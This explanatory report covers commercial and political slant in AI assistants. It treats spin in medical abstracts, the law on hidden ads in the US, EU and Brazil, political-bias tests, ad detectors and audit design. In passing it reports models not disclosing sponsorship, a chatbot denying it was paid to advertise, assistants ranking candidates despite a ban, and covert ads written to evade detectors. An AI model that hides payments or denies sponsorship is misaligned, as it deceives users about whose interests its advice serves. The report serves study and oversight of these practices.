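Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Every model was more susceptible to spin than the human experts who had read the same abstracts in an earlier study. The table shows how much spin raised the average rating.

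| Who rated the treatment | Increase due to spin |
|---|---|
| Models, with no warning | 3.38 |
| Models, given their own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin | 2.59 |
| Models, given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models, told to check for spin and then rate the treatment | 1.14 |
| Human experts, with no warning | 0.71 |

The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, but like the others, it used this ability only when the prompt told it to. The spin also remained when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language.

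Part of the increase may have been reasonable, because the rewritten abstract in the example also reported similar death rates, which gave the models another reason to rate the treatment lower. That can't explain the gap between models and experts, since both read the same texts. A larger test with 150 abstracts from other fields found a smaller increase of 1.99, but GPT-4o had rewritten those abstracts and no experts rated them. All the models are now old, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

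Unlike the unstable doses, spin has a clear direction, because it favours the treatment and therefore whoever sells it. But the sponsor's money need not be the cause. Yun and colleagues point to the pressure on researchers to publish positive findings, which also affects academics with no industry funding. The AI company gains nothing from repeating the spin, and could reduce the effect with a better prompt, with the minor drawback of a longer answer.

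This experiment also cannot show whether models' ratings depend on who paid for a trial, because the abstracts omitted the authors' and journals' names and did not vary the funding. Researchers could add a sentence naming either a drug company or a public body as the funder and compare the ratings. It is not obvious how funding should affect the ratings, since a model that dismissed every industry trial would discard much of what doctors know. A more useful test would be whether a model discounts a weak industry trial more than a strong one.

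In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced a feature that grades the quality of the studies it cites (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The grades could help doctors spot weak evidence, but a carefully run trial can still have a misleading abstract.

### Climate science

Scientists agree on the main facts about climate change, but the subject is politically contested, and oil, gas and coal companies have a great deal to lose from policies based on those facts. Most measurements so far suggest that AI assistants' basic account of climate science is stable. Neither Bisbee and colleagues nor Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT's account depended much on the user's politics.

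Grok is the main exception, since a climate scientist quoted in Scientific American thought its answers had moved away from the research. But one expert's reading of selected answers is weaker evidence than repeated questioning of several assistants.

*Generics in science communication* offers a reason why language models might resist climate denial better than some people do. People often distrust scientists for political reasons, whereas models have no such motives and may accept scientific claims too readily. That would make them more likely to overstate climate research than to dismiss it. Peters and Chin-Yee give an example of such an overstatement, which would not serve an oil company's interests. ChatGPT summarized a study of how climate disinformation affected its participants' beliefs as if the result applied to people in general.

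Companies probably have more to gain from answers about climate policy than from answers about basic climate science. Policy questions include how much a carbon tax would cost and whether natural gas is a sensible replacement for coal. An assistant can favour one side of these questions by choosing which true facts to include, even if it explains the greenhouse effect accurately. Researchers could test for this by asking several assistants about these policies and about particular companies' climate records, and comparing the answers with Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and court documents.

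## What does the law require?

The law deals with hidden payments much more directly than with slant. A payment is hidden if, for example, an assistant recommends a hotel in Lisbon without telling the user that the hotel paid the assistant's operator. Slant can occur without any payment. A user might ask why the government's budget talks collapsed last year and get an answer in which every sentence is true but only one party is described as refusing to compromise.

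Hiding the hotel's payment probably breaks the law in both the United States and the European Union. The account of the budget talks is probably legal in both, although several newer rules are relevant to it. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover the hotel recommendation? | Does it cover the budget account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | In force | Yes | Only if the company misled users about its product |
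| US statement on "suppression of accuracy" in AI | Proposed in July 2026 | Yes | If the slant was deliberate and undisclosed |
| US Youth AI Privacy Act | Bill introduced in 2026 | If the user is a minor | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies since February 2025 | Only if significant harm is likely | Very unlikely |
| EU Digital Services Act, extra duties for ChatGPT | Start around the end of December 2026 | Yes, through a public archive of advertisements | Indirectly, through a duty to assess risks |
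| EU political advertising regulation | Applies since October 2025 | No | No |
| Brazil's election rule | Made for the 2026 elections | No | Only if it recommends, ranks or gives an opinion of parties or candidates |

### Disguised advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this ban with a three-part test for deception, which the law firm Arnold & Porter sets out in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). First, the company must have said, done or left out something likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Third, it must be material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's choice.

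The hotel recommendation meets all three parts. Silence about the payment makes the advice look independent, a reasonable user has no way to tell that it isn't, and many people would choose differently if they knew. Under a 2015 FTC policy on advertisements made to look like something else, such as news articles or search results, an advertisement can be deceptive because it is disguised, even if all its claims about the product are true. The policy predates AI assistants, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the medium. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, models usually didn't mention the sponsorship. A travel website whose assistant did this to real customers would take a considerable legal risk.

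A label may satisfy the law without informing many users. Some versions of the chatbot in *Ads that Talk Back* carried an advertising disclosure, but only 51.7% of participants noticed it (apparently 30 of the 58 who used those versions), and only two clicked on it. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A company whose chatbot made such a denial to customers could be deceiving them even if it labelled its ads.

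Companies also have a commercial reason to keep labels faint. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising disclosure, because the AI seemed less neutral.

Ji and colleagues also report that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies in 2026 about advertising and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. If Congress does not pass the bill before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) points out that President Trump keeps his veto and that most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate.

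### When slant might count as deception

An unpaid slant is not an advertisement, so the 2015 policy does not cover the budget account. The FTC's earlier AI cases concerned companies' claims about what their products could do, such as replace a lawyer or detect weapons. In July 2026 the agency proposed to go further in a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The agency argues that AI companies have led users to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company may be deceiving its users if it steers answers towards an undisclosed aim.

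According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's theory covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". It could therefore apply to a company that slanted its answers to please advertisers, though the FTC's own example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. The theory generally does not cover errors caused by the limits of the technology.

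Whether a slanted answer is deceptive therefore depends on what caused the slant. The budget account could be deceptive if the company told its model to treat one party leniently, but probably not if the same account resulted from one-sided web pages or from preference training that nobody aimed at politics. Gemini's pictures of historically impossible senators are a borderline case, because Google tuned the model deliberately but did not intend to falsify history.

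A company could avoid liability by being open about its aims. Arnold & Porter warns that a line in the terms of service may not be enough, and that even a clear notice could fail if later marketing obscured it. Publishing a system prompt, as xAI does, probably would not be enough either, because few users will read it.

Inside Privacy also lists changes a company makes under political or public pressure as conduct that could raise concerns. Read literally, this would include a company that softened its AI's answers to win federal contracts. But the current administration ordered the FTC to write the statement and seems unlikely to want such a case.

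That order, from December 2025, required the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The main target is Colorado, whose revised AI law, enacted on 14 May 2026, could make AI companies liable when their customers use AI in ways that lead to discrimination. In its announcement, the FTC argued that Colorado appears to be coercing companies into altering answers, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. The dispute is mostly about decisions on jobs, housing and loans, and has little to do with accounts of political events.

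EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, replied that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law, and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, so the courts would have to decide. Congress could override state laws, but Rijo thinks the midterm elections have ruled that out for at least two years. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

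### What the First Amendment allows

American governments can act much more freely against hidden payments than against slant. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and courts generally let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A label saying that a hotel paid for its place fits that description.

If the budget account is speech, it is political speech. In a joint comment on the FTC's draft, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The Court held that platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. It also said that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. The groups argue that AI companies make similar choices when they select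 training text and write system prompts. They add that users have their own right to receive the answers, including ones that officials consider false.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether this reasoning extends to AI. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform would keep its protection if it left decisions about content to an AI tool. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The ACLU (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects some of the purposes people use AI models for, but not others. An answer about budget talks would probably receive more protection than most AI output.

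Public Knowledge and its partners think the government could require some disclosures relevant to slant, and the system prompt is their most useful example. A company has already written its system prompt, so publishing it does not require the company to describe its own values. Under the FTC's draft, a company might have to announce that it puts an ideological aim ahead of accuracy, a requirement the groups compare to a loyalty oath. They would not require companies to publish benchmark results yet, because researchers keep finding flaws in the benchmarks.

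Publishing a system prompt would expose an instruction to favour one party, but not a slant the model learned in training.

### Payments and manipulation in the European Union

EU consumer law dealt with hidden payments before AI assistants existed. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that conceal a payment for a higher ranking. A sentence in a chatbot's answer may not count as a search result, but a company would find that harder to argue now that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

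The AI Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers only purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, and only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Paying €40 too much for a hotel would be unlikely to qualify. Recommending a payday loan to someone already in financial trouble might, and most of the models in the sponsorship experiments did this. For the budget account, a regulator would have to find both a deliberate technique and significant harm, which seems nearly impossible for a single answer.

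Other parts of the AI Act deal with bias mainly before a product's release, through rules on training data, testing and documentation. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to influence how people vote. A general assistant is not intended for that, even if it sometimes has that effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Kuenzler and Schmid conclude that where EU law reduces slant in AI answers, it usually does so as a side effect of rules with another purpose.

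The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires labels that name the sponsor and give the amount paid. It covers messages published on behalf of political actors, and messages that someone would normally pay to publish and that are designed to influence a vote or legislation. It does not cover an AI company's own unpaid account of budget talks. If a campaign in the EU bought web pages to change assistants' answers, as Visigent proposed in Massachusetts, those pages would probably need a label, but an assistant could repeat their contents without it.

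### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In 2025, Kuenzler and Schmid expected most generative AI products not to qualify.

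The extra duties do not apply to OpenAI yet. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the duties start in January 2027.

OpenAI will have to publish an archive of the advertisements it shows in the EU, including each one's advertiser, dates, targeting and reach. It must keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last appears. If OpenAI took money for the hotel recommendation and left the recommendation out of the archive, it would be breaking the law, but outsiders could not discover the payment from the archive. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over failings in its advertisement archive.

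PPC Land also lists a duty to tell users who paid for each advertisement. But the DSA places that duty on online platforms, so it may not apply to a service the Commission has designated as a search engine.

On slanted answers, the DSA will require OpenAI to assess whether ChatGPT harms elections, public debate or media pluralism, reduce the risks it finds, and undergo an independent audit every year. The DSA sets no standard for the budget account itself, so a company could give that answer and still comply if it had taken reasonable steps against the wider risk.

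It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators reject this view, the rules could cover a slanted account when ChatGPT searches the web, but not the same account when it answers from its training.

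Researchers approved by regulators will be able to request data from OpenAI. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. Access may be difficult in practice. The German regulator had received eight such applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six.

Enforcement is slow as well. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu two years after designating it, and at that pace it would reach a decision on ChatGPT in about August 2028. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, roughly $3 billion at OpenAI's current revenue rate. That is large enough to affect the company's behavior before then.

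### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned AI assistants from giving recommendations, rankings or opinions about candidates and parties during that year's elections, even if a user asks for them.

Weeks later, the news agency AFP (2026) asked assistants who the best candidates would be, and at least three (ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini) still ranked politicians. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" favoured two right-leaning politicians, one of whom had ruled out running. President Lula came between second and fifth. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival in the polls, came last or did not appear.

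The court set no specific penalty. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP the court could order a daily fine, but a company could challenge the amount. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said Gemini's answers depend on what users ask. AFP ran its tests about six months before the October vote, so the results do not show whether the companies complied later.

A ban on rankings would be easier to apply than the FTC's draft, because a judge can see whether an answer ranks candidates without having to decide whether the ranking is fair. But the ban misses subtler slant, since an assistant could describe one candidate's achievements at length and another's in a single line and probably still comply. It also prevents the assistant from answering reasonable questions, such as which candidate's policies best match a user's list of priorities.

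### Disclosure, process or content?

Governments can require a company to disclose payments and instructions, to follow a process such as assessing risks and opening its data, or to change the content of its answers. Brazil regulates content, and China does so far more extensively. The DSA mostly imposes process requirements. The FTC's draft is formally about disclosure, but the agency would have to judge content to decide when disclosure was necessary.

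The main objection to content rules is that a government with the power to judge neutrality would itself distort information. Officials have an interest in how assistants explain failed budget talks, for example. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC's draft singles out "equity" and the correction of historical injustices as suspect aims, which treats one side of a political argument as deceptive. A later administration could use the same power against answers about climate science, vaccines or American history. The groups ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning.

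Vague rules make this worse because they give companies a reason to remove more than officials ask, as happens in China. Kuenzler and Schmid have a similar concern about the EU, where the Commission, a political body, oversees much of the enforcement.

But a company can distort information without help from a government. If officials are not allowed to act against slant, the owner of a popular assistant can slant its answers in secret, and users who do not notice have no reason to leave. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it would only be policing misleading commercial statements. On that view, xAI may make Grok as conservative as it likes, as long as it does not advertise Grok as neutral.

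The two sides also disagree about what users expect. The FTC's view is that users expect objectivity. It cited no survey to support this, but Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters were likely to assume that chatbots were neutral, which gives the FTC's view some support. The advocacy groups argue that companies already advertise different aims, since xAI markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" while Anthropic calls Claude safe and accurate. But a user could easily take both descriptions as promises of accuracy.

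The objection is convincing against any rule that requires an official to decide whether an account of budget talks is balanced. It is much weaker against a duty to label payments or publish system prompts, since an official can check compliance without taking a view on the politics. It is harder to say how far the objection applies to process rules. A regulator that reviews OpenAI's risk assessment has to judge whether the company has done enough to protect public debate, even though it does not grade individual answers. OpenAI will try to find out what the regulator would like to see.

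### Relying on competition and users

Kuenzler and Schmid would put more weight on changing companies' incentives. They want lower barriers for new AI companies, so that users can choose among models that are about equally accurate but lean in different directions. They also want users to have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers. They accept that more models would not necessarily reduce bias, and that some new entrants might act in bad faith.

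The EU's Digital Markets Act could help with this, since it prohibits the large companies it calls gatekeepers from favouring their own services. Its list of covered services omits generative AI but includes search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think gatekeeper status for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched". The Commission had not granted that status when it designated ChatGPT under the DSA.

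Competition would help the person looking for a hotel only if disclosure let users tell which assistants take payments. It might not help the person asking about the budget talks, because in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, rival newspapers slant more when their readers are politically divided. Giving users control has a similar drawback, because some would choose the account that blames the other party. Kuenzler and Schmid could accept some of this slant, since their main aim is a wide range of views in public debate rather than a neutral answer from every assistant.

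## Which safeguards work, and how can they be tested?

Keeping advertising away from the model is the best protection against a sponsor who wants a different answer, but it doesn't prevent slant from users' approval, an owner's instructions or planted web pages. The other safeguards also have gaps, and hardly anyone has tested them specifically against commercial influence.

### Separating advertisements from the model

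OpenAI relies on separate systems to keep ChatGPT's answers independent of advertisers. Labelling advertisements would be much weaker protection on its own. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a controlled test of 12 models on 33 physician-written clinical cases, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

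This result does not apply to ChatGPT's ordinary answers, because the model does not normally see the advertisements. It could apply once a user shares an advertisement with the model to ask about it, since the model then reads the advertiser's text. Advertisements are less clearly separated from answers in Microsoft's Copilot. Qiu and Mei report that Copilot's advertisements appear below the answer, but that an "ad voice" introduces them by explaining their connection to the conversation.

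In a weaker kind of separation, the model writes its answer without regard to money, before any advertiser gets involved. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) describes a system that then blends each advertiser's message into a separate copy of the answer and shows the copy with the highest total of usefulness to the user and the advertiser's bid. Suppose a bookshop's copy has a usefulness of 5 and a bid of 2, while a publisher's has a usefulness of 3 and a bid of 5. The publisher wins by 8 to 7 with the less useful answer, and pays 4, just enough to match the bookshop's total. This does not protect the user much, but an auditor could compare the original answer with the sponsored one if the platform kept both.

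Even with separation, advertising can still influence answers more slowly, through training and the choice of which version to release. Suppose a company tests two new versions of its model and users rate them equally. One more often ends its answers by suggesting things to buy, which leads to conversations where advertisers bid more, so it earns $10.60 per thousand conversations, compared with $10 for the other. If the company releases that version because it earns more, advertising has changed the answers even though the model never received an advertisement. Ten such choices in a row would raise income per conversation by about 79%, and users might well notice that the assistant had become more commercial.

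There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses advertising results to train its models or to decide which version to release, but it collects data that would make this possible. OpenAI says it uses the performance of early advertisements, and users' feedback on them, to make advertising more relevant. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, views and taps are also used to judge how well the advertising works. To prevent these figures from influencing the model, a company would have to keep them out of both training and release decisions, and let an outsider check that it had.

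The slower route might also be harmless. Ji and colleagues propose testing whether better service raises advertising revenue per interaction when users' intentions, the amount of advertising and conditions for advertisers are comparable. If it does, advertising would give the company a reason to improve its answers. That would be less reassuring for politics, because OpenAI keeps advertisements out of political conversations, so an accurate answer there earns nothing from advertisers.

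### Tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, and both use their own models as graders. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The scoring covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason.

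The older models' worst-case scores were only 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's 30% improvement started from a low level. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. But that total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of political answers could show signs of bias and the estimate would still hold. The test also left out web search, so it would miss slant from pages that campaigns and companies pay to place.

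Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded models' responses to paired requests from opposing political sides. A model loses marks if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

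The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that tells Claude to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini still scored highest, but GPT-5's 89% might have been higher with similar instructions.

Hall, one of the political scientists behind the large survey of perceived slant, argues in *AI’s Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. A model may miss a bias it shares, and the public is unlikely to trust the result. His team also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

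Anthropic checked its grader against others. GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The grading is therefore consistent, but two models trained on similar text could share a bias. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex. Claude failed such pairs, which seems the better judgement, since one side got an essay and the other very little.

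In the survey, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models in the late summer of 2025, yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test that autumn. Both results could be right, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request and still favour abolition when a user asks whether to keep it. A test based mainly on paired requests can therefore miss slant in the answers people get by default.

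Outside researchers have since applied Anthropic's method more widely. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) graded 12,318 pairs from 11 models in 16 languages and found 14.5% of them uneven. When three different models judged the same pairs, the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Changing the judge could therefore shift the result by about 11 points, more than the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's results. But the judges agreed that the worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. Such tests are probably more useful for finding weak topics, or for comparing two versions of a model with the same judge, than for giving a model an overall score.

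### Published prompts and rules

A published system prompt lets outsiders see what a company has told its model to do, which is how reporters traced some of Grok's changes. Anthropic publishes Claude's and says the prompt can make a substantial difference to political answers but is not foolproof. Businesses that build on Claude do not have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness and can configure it to reflect their own views. Outsiders also have no easy way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

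As with activation steering, a company could influence answers without putting anything in the prompt. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting word probabilities while the model writes, so that an advertisement fits naturally into the answer. For example, the software might raise the chance of a sponsor's name appearing next from 2% to 10%.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents about how their models should behave. Outsiders can use these to hold the companies to account, though the documents do not prevent slant. OpenAI based the example answers in its bias test on its own rules. An independent group could also write example answers based on those rules and grade the results itself.

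### Detecting hidden advertisements

Software may find advertisements that readers miss in a chatbot's answer. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that many participants in their experiment thought the chatbot had influenced their decisions. A detector could warn users about an advertisement, or remove it, before it influences them.

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on real answers from AI search engines, to which models had added advertisements. They then tried to evade the detectors with covert advertisements, written by newer models, that mention a product without seeming to promote it. The table shows the share of advertisements each detector found.

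| Detector | Original style | Covert, by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, marking individual words | 99.8% | 99% |
| BERT, marking individual words | 98.3% | 91–93% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 63–71% |
| Random forest, a very light method | 91.4% | 43% |

The best detector's performance hardly dropped, but an ad blocker would ideally run on the user's own phone or laptop, where lighter methods are more practical. False alarms could also be a problem when advertisements are rare. The published figures imply that ModernBERT wrongly flagged about 0.2% of answers without advertisements, and the random forest about 5%. In 10,000 answers containing 100 covert advertisements, ModernBERT would find 99 and raise about 22 false alarms, while the random forest would find 43 and raise more than 500.

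All the advertisements in this experiment were artificial, because there was no public collection of real ones. Advertisers may also get better at hiding advertisements. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) assembled 58,999 answers with embedded advertisements to help models embed them more smoothly. Models trained on the best examples scored higher for both usefulness to the user and likelihood of a click. The same collection could also help train detectors.

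Detectors that look for a product and the words that promote it would probably miss a history of the Calder Steel strike that left out the shooting, because such a history need not promote anything.

### Promises not to advertise

A company that sells no advertising has no advertisers to please, so an ad-free pledge also removes the slower influence advertisers could have through a model's training. Anthropic made such a pledge on 4 February 2026, according to Vice. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not ask for.

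Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with advertising would have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argues that advertisements kept separate from the answers would still reward the company for prolonging conversations, although the most helpful conversation may be short. It adds that developers do not fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so advertising could have unpredicted effects.

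Anthropic seems to be keeping the promise. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Rijo (2026) found no advertising business in the documents the company filed in October to list its shares. Its income came from subscriptions and usage charges.

The promise may not last, since Anthropic says only that it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy. Google's founders warned in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines, and then built one of the world's largest advertising businesses. Google and Amazon, another large seller of advertising, both own stakes in Anthropic.

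Anthropic also advertised the pledge. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which had the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." This gives the company a commercial reason to keep its word, since customers would notice if it broke such a prominent promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. They could resist shareholders who wanted advertising, but they could also change their minds.

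### Open and publicly funded models

Open-weight models are easier to audit because researchers can control their instructions and keep a fixed copy. Using a fixed copy rules out unannounced changes like the one Maier and colleagues suspected in GPT-4o.

Openness does not make a model neutral, though. Llama 4, an open-weight model, had the lowest score in Anthropic's test, and the open-weight models in the sponsorship experiments also favoured sponsors when told to. A company can also add its own system prompt and advertisements to an open model, so users of its product would still depend on that company.

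A publicly funded assistant would depend on the government instead of advertisers or subscribers. This could bias its answers, just as Argentine newspapers ran fewer stories about corruption when they received more government advertising. Funding fixed for several years and an independent board would probably reduce this risk. The case for public funding rests mostly on arguments like these, because the main audits of political answers did not compare a publicly funded assistant with a commercial one.

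### Designing a counterfactual audit

The most direct way to test whether advertising changes a model's answers is to ask an advertising-funded version and an ad-free version the same questions. Researchers could ask about documented events, such as strikes and oil spills, in the histories of companies that advertise on the assistant and similar companies that do not. They would put each question to both versions on the same day, in new conversations with memory switched off.

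The researchers would then remove any advertisements and anything else that identified the version. They would ask raters to judge whether each answer was favourable to the company, without telling them which companies advertised.

To see how many answers this takes, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of favourable answers in the two versions. The number needed from each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

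The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a change from 50% to 45%, the expression in square brackets is 0.4975 and the denominator is 0.0025, so *n* is about 1,560. For a change from 50% to 49%, *n* is about 39,200, roughly 25 times as large, because the difference is five times smaller and the formula squares it.

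If raters misjudge one in ten favourable answers and one in ten unfavourable ones, a real difference of 5 percentage points looks like 4, and the audit needs about 2,450 answers from each version. Researchers should decide in advance which comparison matters most, because someone who tests 20 topics separately can expect one false alarm by chance.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so asking 1,560 different questions once is better than asking 156 questions ten times. Wording also matters. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, differences between prompts on the same topic and in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation in where a model's neutral answers fell between the two sides.

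The audit should also vary who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Answers changed little when the user claimed to be an academic auditor instead of giving no identity, possibly because the models already responded as if to a researcher. When asked to describe the likely user, they usually described a researcher. Both versions should therefore receive the same questions from the same mixture of simulated users.

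Researchers who want to study only answers that appear with an advertisement need many more questions. Collecting 1,560 such answers would take about 6,000 commercial questions if about a quarter of them drew advertisements, as in SE Ranking's study. It would take about 55,000 questions if advertisements appeared once per 35 conversations, the rate Friedler and colleagues found. Political questions may never attract an advertisement, but the audit could still compare the two versions' answers to them.

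### When the free version is weaker

A free plan may differ from a paid one because it uses a weaker model, not because of advertising. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), a consumer experiment modelled on the offers of ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, the free option came with an older and more limited AI. Such a model might leave the shooting out of the Calder Steel story because it has less information about the strike.

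Comparing advertisers with the companies that do not advertise helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the share of favourable answers about advertisers is 6 percentage points higher in the free version than in the paid version, and the share about similar companies that do not advertise is 5 points higher. Most of the difference then probably comes from the weaker model, and only 1 point could be due to advertising. Detecting that point would take even more answers than the 39,200 above, because it is calculated from four measured shares instead of two.

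ChatGPT may offer a cleaner comparison. OpenAI lets users of the free plan turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day. Researchers could create many free accounts and turn off advertisements for a random half of them. If OpenAI confirmed that both groups used the same model and system prompt, the model's quality could not explain a difference between the two groups' answers.

OpenAI also introduced advertising at different times in different countries. It announced on 26 March 2026 that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow the United States, and on 7 May that Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea would be next. Anyone who had saved answers from all these countries since February could check whether the answers changed when advertising began in each one. Caucus AI already stores chatbots' answers about American candidates along with their sources, according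 to NOTUS, so such an archive is feasible.

An outsider would need some help from the company to run a convincing audit. Most importantly, the company would have to disclose which model and system prompt produced each answer, whether the conversation was eligible for advertisements, and which pages the assistant retrieved. It would also have to permit automated accounts and treat them like other accounts.

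Comparing accounts or countries would not reveal the slower route, by which advertising revenue could influence the training of a model that everyone uses. The answers would change equally with and without advertisements. Checking for this influence would require access to the company's training rewards and to the measures it uses to decide what to release.

### Who chooses the standard?

Every test of neutrality depends on someone's choice of standard. The choice matters little for many questions, but reasonable standards conflict when a user asks whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming.

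| Standard | What a good answer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between parties | Presents both sides' views with equal care | Can make a settled fact look open |
| Fidelity to evidence | Says yes and explains how scientists know | Someone has to decide what is settled |
| Approval from both sides | Satisfies Democrats and Republicans alike | Both sides can approve of a mistake |

Suppose that an oil company starts to advertise and the assistant's answer changes from a plain yes to an account of two competing views. The new answer is more balanced but less faithful to the evidence. Approval could rise or fall, depending on whether more Republicans start to approve of the answer than Democrats stop approving of it. An auditor who chose the standard after seeing the results could therefore report either an improvement or a decline.

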